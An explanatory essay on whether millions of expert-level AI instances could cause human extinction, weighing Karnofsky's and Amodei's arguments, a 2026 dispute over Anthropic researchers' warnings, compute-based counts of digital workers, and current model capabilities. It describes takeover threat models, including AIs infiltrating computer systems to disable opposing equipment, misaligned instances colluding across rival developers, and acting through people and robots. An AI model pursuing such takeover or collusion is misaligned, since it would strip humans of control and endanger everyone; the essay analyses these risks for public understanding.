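# Could Many Expert-Level AI Instances Cause Human Extinction?

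## The claim, the doubt, and the four steps between them

Some researchers and executives in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry believe that AI could kill every human being. In one version of their argument, a developer that has built one program able to work like a human expert can run millions of copies of it at once, and that many copies might defeat humanity if something turned them against people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. The argument's best-known image, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He first used the phrase in a hopeful 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and in January 2026 made it central to his account of AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of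 Technology*. Many people, including AI researchers, find the step from expert-level software to human extinction implausible or too vaguely described to check.

### Models, weights and instances

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound and gradually adjust the weights to improve its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, says the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

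Running the finished model, called inference, is a separate and much smaller job. An instance is one running copy of the model, with the weights loaded onto some chips, working on one task. The developer can create more instances, even a million, by loading the same weights onto more chips. All of them have the same skills and flaws. They differ in their task and in the text they are given, so one instance has no information about another's work unless something passes it along.

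A model by itself only answers prompts. To have it carry out tasks, developers wrap it in an ordinary program, and the result is called an agent. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes how an agent runs in a loop in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026). The program sends the model a goal and the current situation, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action, records the result, and prompts it again. Some agents repeat this loop for days without anyone checking on them.

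The whole argument depends on the economics of copying. A second human expert needs as many years of schooling as the first, but a second AI instance needs only a copy of a file, plus chips and electricity for as long as it runs. Karnofsky compares this with Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs each user very little to run. The chips used to train a model are free for other work once training ends, so a developer would already own the hardware to run a large workforce of instances. Running them would still cost money, and the supply of chips would limit their number. One company would not necessarily control that number, because some developers release their weights for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can then start their own instances.

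### Karnofsky's version and Amodei's

Karnofsky assumes AIs without bodies or superhuman intelligence, each able to do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. He contrasts this with the older argument, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about a single AI clever enough to out-think and out-invent everyone. He thinks numbers alone are enough to create the danger. If something with human-like skills wanted to disempower humanity, and had a population in the same range as humanity's or larger, then "we've got a civilization-level problem". He roughly estimated that there would be several hundred million copies at the start. He compares this to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would worry about that planet, and he sees no reason to worry less about software.

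He assumes, for the sake of argument, that humans "for some weird reason" keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow them. This is a large assumption, and it leaves him with only the question of whether the AIs would win, by which he means that people end up killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

Amodei's machines are stronger. He had set out what he means by "powerful AI" in the 2024 essay, and in the later one he repeats the definition in full:

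- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It has every interface that a person working virtually has, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control and internet access. With these it can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, more skilfully than the most capable humans.
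- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carries them out on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones.
- The resources that trained it can run millions of instances, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world and other software may hold them up.
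- The instances can work independently or together, perhaps with groups of them fine-tuned (trained a little further) for particular tasks.

To show why this worries him, Amodei imagines 50 million such people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser would think of a country that can take ten mental steps in the time everyone else takes one. He writes that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he treats whether it would choose to as the key question. He rejects both the view that AIs will simply obey because developers train them to and the opposite view that training must make them seek power.

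The best-known versions of the claim describe different kinds of AI worker. Here, "expert-level" means something between the two, an AI that can do the remote-working part of a job as well as a top human professional in that field. Superintelligent AI would be far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Amodei's geniuses are already some way towards superintelligence because of their speed, so an argument that works for them may fail for many instances that are only expert-level.

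### Four outcomes that share the word "doom"

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote odds of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Four outcomes need to be distinguished.

A catastrophe is enormous harm from which humanity may still recover. A Wall Street Journal explainer, republished by the Hindustan Times as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026), gives the example of cyberattacks that take down power grids or financial systems and lead to a breakdown of social order.

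In a takeover, AIs seize effectively all power from humans against their will. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, AIs do this by infiltrating computer systems around the world until they can disable or control most of the equipment that anyone might use against them.

Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they survive. A takeover would disempower them by force, but they could also lose control peacefully. The Hindustan Times piece describes a future like that of the film *WALL-E*, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer direct, or even understand, the course of their future.

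Extinction is the death of every human. A plague that killed 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because 83 million would survive. In "AI 2027", a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, superintelligent systems marginalize people and then, by the mid-2030s, exterminate them because they are inconvenient.

### The dispute of September 2026

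On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

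Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee, then agreed with him in public. Hubinger leads alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, whose post Newport also reproduces, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which covers much besides extinction.

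Coxon and Hubinger were both talking about AI more capable than the models of the day. In a follow-up that NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes, Hubinger called the risk from those models low and said he worried about superintelligence arising from "recursive self-improvement". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN current models might do great damage to infrastructure but could not outsmart people at the level extinction would require. Both men fear an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces ever more capable AI. A population of expert-level instances could start such a loop, since AI research is itself a job for experts working at computers. But Hubinger's figure is for superintelligence, and it does not simply carry over to a population that stays expert-level.

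Some people suspected Coxon of marketing. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI. Whether he is sincere is less interesting than whether he is right, because sincere people can be wrong about what software can do.

The more serious reply was that the claim lacked detail. CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried on 17 September, called the details "so sparse" and asked how even the most powerful software would kill billions of people in a decade. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that "you need to be able to prove or disprove" scientific claims, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University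 with a second doctorate in microbiology, complained of "handwaving" and asked for a chain of physical evidence. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, called the arguments "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Coxon conceded that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey".

Those who believe in the danger have a reason not to name a specific method. In Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone who doubts that the CIA could kill him and asks for one method. Told "a gun", he says he will wear a bulletproof vest. The discussion then turns to vests and neglects the general point that a far stronger opponent will find some way. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and expects a self-improving AI to come up with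 methods humans can't imagine. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh finds this argument annoying and calls it a catch-22, in which only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do.

Alexander's point is fair, but it assumes a vastly superior opponent, and a population of expert-level instances is not one, at least at first. Human experts ought to be able to outline whatever a very large number of experts could do. Anyone who argues that many expert-level instances could cause extinction therefore owes critics more detail than someone who argues that a superintelligence could.

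Khlaaf's objection holds for the forecast as a whole. Ten years of survival would hardly refute an estimate of a little over 10%, because survival is much more likely than not under that estimate. The forecast's parts are easier to test. Engineers can count chips and estimate how many instances they would run, researchers can observe what models do when they have a chance to disobey, and biologists know something about how far a disease can spread.

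### The four steps

To get from many expert-level instances to extinction, an argument has to establish four things:

1. Enough instances exist, and they are able enough at enough kinds of work, to be a match for human institutions.
2. Something turns them against people. The instances may be misaligned, that is, pursuing aims that their developers and users did not intend, or a person, group or government may direct them to do harm.
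3. They take control from humans, or gain the means to kill on a vast scale without taking control first.
4. Everyone dies.

Most well-known treatments cover only some of these steps. Karnofsky argues from the first step to the third and assumes the second. Amodei's thought experiment also ends with a country able to take over the world, which leaves the fourth step open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for losing control of AI: the capability to undermine human control, the propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. It also notes that experts disagree on whether the result could be as extreme as extinction. A team at the research organisation RAND started with the last step. One of its members explains in Scientific American that they cared only about "a complete wipeout of our species" and asked whether AI could succeed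 in an attempt, leaving aside whether it would ever try.

People often raise four doubts in ordinary conversation: software has no body, people can unplug it, there are many humans scattered over the whole planet, and a program would have no reason to kill anyone.

The last of these objections challenges the second step. Amodei illustrates it with a Roomba, which nobody expects to go on a killing spree because such an impulse would have nowhere to come from. The objection doesn't apply if a human gives the order. It also bears on the fourth step, since AIs that already held power might have no motive to wipe people out. Soares replies that AIs could kill people without aiming to, because if they wanted more computers and cared nothing for people, they could make the world uninhabitable for humans.

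AIs' lack of a body is mainly a problem for the third step, because holding territory or making weapons requires physical work. It matters again at the fourth step if the killing does too. Karnofsky and Amodei both reply that AIs could operate robots and act through people, so the disagreement is over how much AIs could do in the physical world by giving instructions through a computer. Walsh adds that the argument confuses intelligence with power. In his example, an AI that wants to cover the planet in paperclip factories is obstructed by planning rules, lawsuits and protesters standing in front of the bulldozers.

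The third step also covers unplugging the AIs. Karnofsky accepts that an off switch would make a takeover harder for hostile AIs but doubts that it would stop a large population of them. Much depends on whether people would notice in time and know which machines to turn off. Some people expect rival companies and governments, each with its own AIs, to keep one another in check, but he argues that this would fail if the AIs sided with each other.

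The number of people and how widely they are spread matter only for the fourth step. A reader could accept that AIs might seize every government on Earth and still doubt that they could, or would, kill everyone, including people in remote villages.

The first step attracts less popular doubt than the others. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven. His objection weakens Coxon's and Hubinger's fear more than Karnofsky's, which requires only human-level skill, but unevenness could also leave a population of supposed experts unable to do some essential job. The size of that population is easier to estimate, because it depends on how many chips there are and how much computing each instance uses, and there are published figures for both.

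## Counting how many expert-level instances could run

Every estimate of the number of AI workers divides the computing power available for running a model by the computing power that one worker uses. Both are measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer, or in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. People have done this division in three ways, and their estimates for one developer range from about 100,000 to several hundred million workers.

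### Training compute divided by running cost

Karnofsky's several hundred million comes from a footnote to his Cold Takes post. He took his inputs from "biological anchors", a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing a transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run:

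10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 32 million seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of running time. With as much computing as it used for training, the developer could run 300 million instances for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training had taken only four months, the same chips would be fast enough to run about 950 million instances at once.

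Both inputs were assumptions Karnofsky made in 2022 to fit an early arrival of AI, around 2036. He assumed that running the AI would take a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and that training it would take ten times the compute she expected to be available by that year. He noted that her central values would give an even larger population.

The training figure of 10³⁰ operations now looks too high for an expert-level model that arrives in the next few years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's whole fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, meaning that its peak speed matched that of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). If each H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the fleet runs at 40% of its peak, it would need about 45 years to perform 10³⁰ operations.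 Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to the "AI 2027" scenario, expected the largest training run before the spring of 2027 to use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If a run of that size produced an expert-level model, Karnofsky's division would give about 6 million instance-years.

This method implies that if the computing needed to run each instance is fixed, a developer can run more instances when expert-level AI takes more computing to train. Someone who expects such AI soon, and so expects it to take less computing to train, should therefore expect a smaller first population. The method also leaves out hardware that the training run didn't use. In Dean's forecast, training takes only 20 to 40% of a leading company's computing, so the company could run a few times more instances than it could on the training hardware alone.

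Karnofsky's estimate that running one instance takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s has held up better. Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP to generate one. At 100 tokens per second, that is 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Chips that run models reach only about 5 to 30% of their peak speed, so one such instance would need hardware with a peak speed between about 3 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a range that includes Karnofsky's estimate.

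### Counting tokens

The October 2025 estimate counts the text that models produce. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first was based on computing capacity. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Given the compute GPT-5 uses per token, that is enough to produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Businesses that connect their own software to the model added a quarter as much again, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

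The next step is to decide how many tokens a human gets through in a day. People think much more than they write, so Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words per minute, which over eight hours comes to about 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This approach assumes that a GPT-5 token is equivalent to a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 used on real tasks, in tests from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. On software tasks that take a human an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by those figures gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining both approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's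 largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

These are digital workers, each defined as the amount of AI running time needed to match one human's working day on tasks the AI can do. The unit measures output, which can differ considerably from the number of instances running at any moment because an instance can run for more than eight hours a day. An instance that generates 100 tokens per second around the clock produces 8.6 million tokens a day, which at GPT-5's rates is the work of between one and eleven digital workers. The unit also leaves out every task that the AI can't do, so the figure of seven million digital workers in 2025 does not mean seven million experts, and Epoch AI warned against reading it as a count of jobs that AI could take over.

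### Counting brains

An older approach divides the available computing by the computing power of a human brain. Nobody knows that figure well, but a common estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day then gives:

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 workers

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of seven million. That ratio doesn't match the numbers, since seven million is about 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded figure.

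The gap comes from how much computing a day's work is assumed to take. If a digital worker uses as much computing per token and as many tokens per task as GPT-5, its day takes between 8 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A brain running for 24 hours takes nearly 9 × 10¹⁹, at least 18 times as much, and a third of that covers hours when the human is asleep. Karnofsky's 300 million is 2,700 times the brain-based count because he assumes that his developer has about 270 times as much computing per year as OpenAI was using to run models, and that each instance needs a tenth as much as in the brain-based count.

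The token count deserves the most weight of the three, at least when it uses the number of tokens a model actually spent on real work. The brain figure is a guess about what software would need if it worked as efficiently as a brain, and no existing model was built to match it. The data on tokens per task come mostly from programming, though, and a future model that can do every remote expert's job might need far more or far fewer tokens for some of that work.

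### How fast the instances would work

A developer can use the same chips to run many slow instances or a few fast ones. Dean considers a chip he expects in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion weights. The weights take up 5 terabytes of the chip's memory. Another 11 terabytes are free to store data about the text each instance has read so far. If each instance has read 20,000 tokens, a chip has room for 440 instances, all sharing one copy of the weights. A thousand chips can then run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens per second each.

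Alternatively, the developer can spread each copy of the weights over ten chips and serve only ten instances from it. The thousand chips then run 1,000 instances at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each instance is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so the chips produce about a fifteenth as much text in total.

Dean expects developers to settle between these extremes. His headline forecast is that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. That is equivalent to 50 million people. His detailed table has only 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the same months. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so this is roughly 32 times human speed by the same measure, and the total falls to 19 million people. The AIs in the scenario are superintelligent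 by then. They are closest to expert level in early 2027, when the table has 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, equivalent to about 5 million people.

The hardware part of this forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean projected that 18 million H100-equivalents would exist by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

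Thinking speed is a poor guide to working speed, however, because current models use many more tokens than people do for the same work. An agent that writes 100 tokens per second produces words about 12 times as fast as a person thinks. But if it needs GPT-5's 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a person's day of work, it will take between 2 and 22 hours. At Dean's 500 words per second, the same work would take between 20 minutes and 3.3 hours, which is 2.4 to 24 times human speed. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times may also overstate working speed, since he based it on how quickly models read and write.

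### The token count with 2026 figures

Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), far more than the 480,000 in the October estimate. It reports that OpenAI split its computing that year about evenly between research and running models for users. Only forecasts are available for the end of 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside predictions that OpenAI's data centres would grow from 1.9 gigawatts of power to 5 or 6 during the year. Because newer chips do more with each watt, it expected computing power to grow about fourfold, which would bring OpenAI to roughly 7 million H100-equivalents.

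Converting a chip count into a number of workers requires knowing how many tokens a chip produces in a day and how many tokens a day's work takes. The October estimate implies that one H100-equivalent produces about 40 million tokens a day (19 trillion divided by 480,000). For a day's work, GPT-5's figures of 0.8 million and 8 million tokens can serve as the low and high values. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an early 2026 blog post from 01.me, provides a middle value of 2.9 million, based on 100 tokens per second for eight hours. The post gives that speed as the measured level for leading agents of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it assumes that eight hours at that speed equals one employee's day.

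| Chips doing the work | H100-equivalents | Tokens a day | Digital workers at 8 million tokens each | At 2.9 million | At 0.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, half its fleet, end of 2025 | 0.87 million | 35 trillion | 4 million | 12 million | 44 million |
| OpenAI, half its fleet, end of 2026 (forecast) | 3.5 million | 140 trillion | 18 million | 49 million | 175 million |
| OpenAI, whole fleet, end of 2026 (forecast) | 7 million | 280 trillion | 35 million | 97 million | 350 million |
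| Every AI chip running in the world, end of 2025 | 16 million | 640 trillion | 80 million | 220 million | 800 million |

A reasonable central guess is therefore that one leading developer could run about 50 million digital workers at the end of 2026, roughly seven times Epoch AI's 2025 median. Around 16 million instances running continuously at 100 tokens per second would do that much work. The estimate of 50 million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

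The weakest input is the cost per token, which is still GPT-5's. Prices suggest that this cost may have risen for the best models. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, while Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) lists a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at $30. If running costs rose in line with prices, the table's count of 49 million instances would fall to 16 million. The same page lists GPT-6 Luna at $1, so the count would be far higher if a model that cheap could do an expert's work.

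The blog post estimates 6.8 million digital employees worldwide, far fewer than the table does. It assumes only 6 million chips, of which 60% run models, and less than half as many tokens per chip as the table does. It also counts only the employees working at any one moment, so with three eight-hour shifts a day its chips would do the work of about 20 million. The table's chip-to-token rate is close to Dean's, given how rough the figures are. Dean's 600,000 fast copies would write 22 trillion tokens a day on about 1 million H100-equivalents, and the table's rate would give 40 trillion.

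As the last row of the table shows, all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would have supported around 220 million digital workers at the middle rate. Karnofsky expected the first few hundred million AIs to earn money, rent more hardware and quickly become billions. To grow much beyond 220 million, they would have needed chips that nobody had made yet, or ways to get more work from each chip, which Karnofsky also expected them to look for.

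Actual traffic is a less useful check than it seems. In May 2026 Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about 105 trillion a day. At 2.9 million tokens a day each, that would be 36 million digital workers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in October that its services for developers and businesses alone handled nearly 32 billion tokens per minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

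But "processed" tokens include those a model reads, and an agent rereads much of the same material on each pass through its loop. Vantage estimates that 96% of GPT-6 Luna's tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, were input, and that the provider could reuse earlier work for 78% of that input. If output were also 4% of Google's tokens, the estimate of 36 million digital workers would fall to 1.5 million. One cheap OpenAI model may be a bad guide to Google's traffic, but the example shows how much the estimate can depend on whether input is counted.

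It also weakens a check in the October 2025 estimate, which compared OpenAI's 19 trillion generated tokens with 35 trillion a day at Google. That month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, OpenAI said its developer service was processing 6 billion tokens per minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. This figure, which is also for tokens processed, is about twice what Epoch AI had assumed for that service.

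Individual users' totals have the same problem. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's heaviest internal user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. The full total would mean that one person is directing the equivalent of more than 1,100 digital workers, but the equivalent is only about 45 if 4% of the tokens are output.

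### What would lower the count

The largest risk to these estimates is probably that expert-level work will need longer reasoning than they assume. Models do better on hard problems when they write out more working before they answer, which uses more tokens. The METR tasks behind the GPT-5 figures took humans an hour, and multiplying by eight assumes that a day-long task needs only eight times as many tokens. A project that lasts weeks involves planning, checking and starting again after mistakes, so token use could grow faster than the length of the task. If expert-level work took ten times as many tokens as the table's middle column assumes, the 49 million instances would fall to about 5 million. A developer might also reach expert level early by letting a weaker model reason for a very long time, and its first population of instances would then be small.

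Working through menus and mouse clicks adds to the time and computation a task takes. 01.me cites research in which agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a task needed, and later steps were up to three times slower than early ones.

Memory also limits how many instances can run, and a count in FLOP doesn't account for it. In Dean's example, a chip serves 440 instances, each keeping track of 20,000 tokens of text. An expert working on a big project might need 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long book, and the chip would then have room for only 44 instances. Even when everything fits, the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored text from memory for every token it generates. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, so Dean based his forecast on memory speed. Epoch AI likewise cautions that H100-equivalents are a more accurate measure for training than for other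 uses, since chips with the same peak computing speed can have very different memories.

Developers also want their chips for other things. Dean forecasts that by late 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its computing power for research experiments, 22% for generating training data, 20% for training and 13% for serving customers. Only 6% will go to running AI researchers, because running more of them would leave too few chips for their experiments. Outside the big developers, companies use AI chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements, among other things. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. Someone could run expert-level instances on the other chips, but would first have to buy, rent or steal access to them.

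Construction may also fall behind. In *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, Tangermann relays reports from spring 2026 that roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States faced delay or cancellation, and that electrical components were in short supply.

### What would raise it

The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in a 01.me blog post. If that continued for two years after the first expert-level model, the same chips could run 25 to 100 times as many instances of equal skill. Developers have mostly spent such savings on making models better. The post predicts that they will keep doing so until about 2028, so a digital employee will cost about the same but do better work, and that they will then offer cheaper models that are good enough for most jobs.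 It projects 62 million digital employees worldwide in 2028 and 1.4 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is hard to reproduce, since multiplying 6.8 million by the assumed tenfold growth in chips and fourteenfold gain in efficiency gives about 950 million.

Dean expects a similar saving to come sooner. In his forecast, the best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming much more capable, because AI researchers find better algorithms. This forecast depends on the scenario's intelligence explosion, and he describes this part of his work as far more conditional than the chip forecasts.

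New data centres are a more certain source of growth. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt site (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The site would have more than five times the capacity of all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Tangermann describes a memo in which the company said it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. If it does, and chips' performance per watt keeps improving by about a third per year, OpenAI would have around 115 million H100-equivalents. Half of them would support between 300 million and 3 billion digital workers, if each worker needed as much compute as GPT-5. Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million would then be about right for a single company six years before his date, although his training figure was far too high for the models of 2026.

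Chip factories may limit this growth more than power stations. 01.me calculates that half the world's electricity could run 2.6 billion digital employees, while half of one year's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, would supply chips for only about 75 million. Money is also a limit, as Epoch AI expects companies' spending on AI chips and data centres to run at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of existing chips. After that, quadrupling their computing every year would require total spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Tens of millions of expert-level workers are one of the few things that might do that, so the spending limit might not hold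 in the scenario that worries Karnofsky.

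## Judging what that many instances could get done

One leading developer could perhaps run 50 million digital workers at the end of 2026, but the "digital worker" unit covers only tasks that AI can already do. Fifty million instances that could only translate could not defeat human institutions. The number matters only if the instances can do most of what experts do and a very large group can get much more done than a small one.

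### How close current models are to expert level

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI has reached expert level in any field. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary space, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. A linear rule for moving the points of such a space keeps a flat slice intact if every point in the slice stays in it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every linear rule that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor keeps some slice intact other than the whole space and the single point at the origin. An internal Claude model built a rule that does not. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent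 rebuild of the proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. The proof passed three separate checking programs.

A month earlier, the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can gain on problems whose inputs have no special pattern. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

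Cryptography offers a similar case. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, though the attack affects no system in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the model worked for 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000, and that people contributed mainly by encouraging it not to give up.

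That comes to almost $1,700 an hour. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, so one instance writing 100 tokens per second produces about $11 worth of text an hour. Mythos Preview may cost more per token, and input tokens cost extra, but the gap suggests that many instances worked on HAWK at once. If so, one expert-level result currently takes a good deal more computing than one digital worker uses.

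Models seem further from expert level in programming. FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a model's changes to a software project by whether its maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest among the models it compares. Without a score for top human programmers on the same tasks, the exact gap to expert level is unknown. But a professional whose colleagues rejected half of her work would need close supervision.

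Models also differ greatly in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a share of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October the firm had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so frequent guessing is not inevitable in a language model. Guessing does more damage in a large group of instances than in a single conversation, because other instances may build on the wrong answer before anyone notices it.

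Even the mathematical results are uneven. An Anthropic researcher announced a proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, settling another long-standing question. The paper, written with Claude, was nearly 100 pages long, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written" that it was hard to use. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

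The evidence is weakest for work without a clear right answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026), who expects very fast progress, still calls current AIs worse than humans at almost everything and complains that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

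The models of late 2026 are expert-level at many well-defined problems, and sometimes much better than that, but they can't yet do all the work in most experts' jobs that can be done remotely. For a population of instances taking on human institutions, the weakest skills matter more than the strongest, because a large project has many steps and can fail at any of them. If each of 20 steps goes right 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the project succeeds only 36% of the time. At a company, people can step in and repair such failures, but instances working against people would have to do without most of that help.

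### What large numbers add

If an expert-level model existed, the simplest benefit of running many instances would be division of labour. A thousand instances can read a thousand documents, or search a thousand programs for security flaws, in the time one instance needs for one. The output of this kind of work grows almost in proportion to the number of instances.

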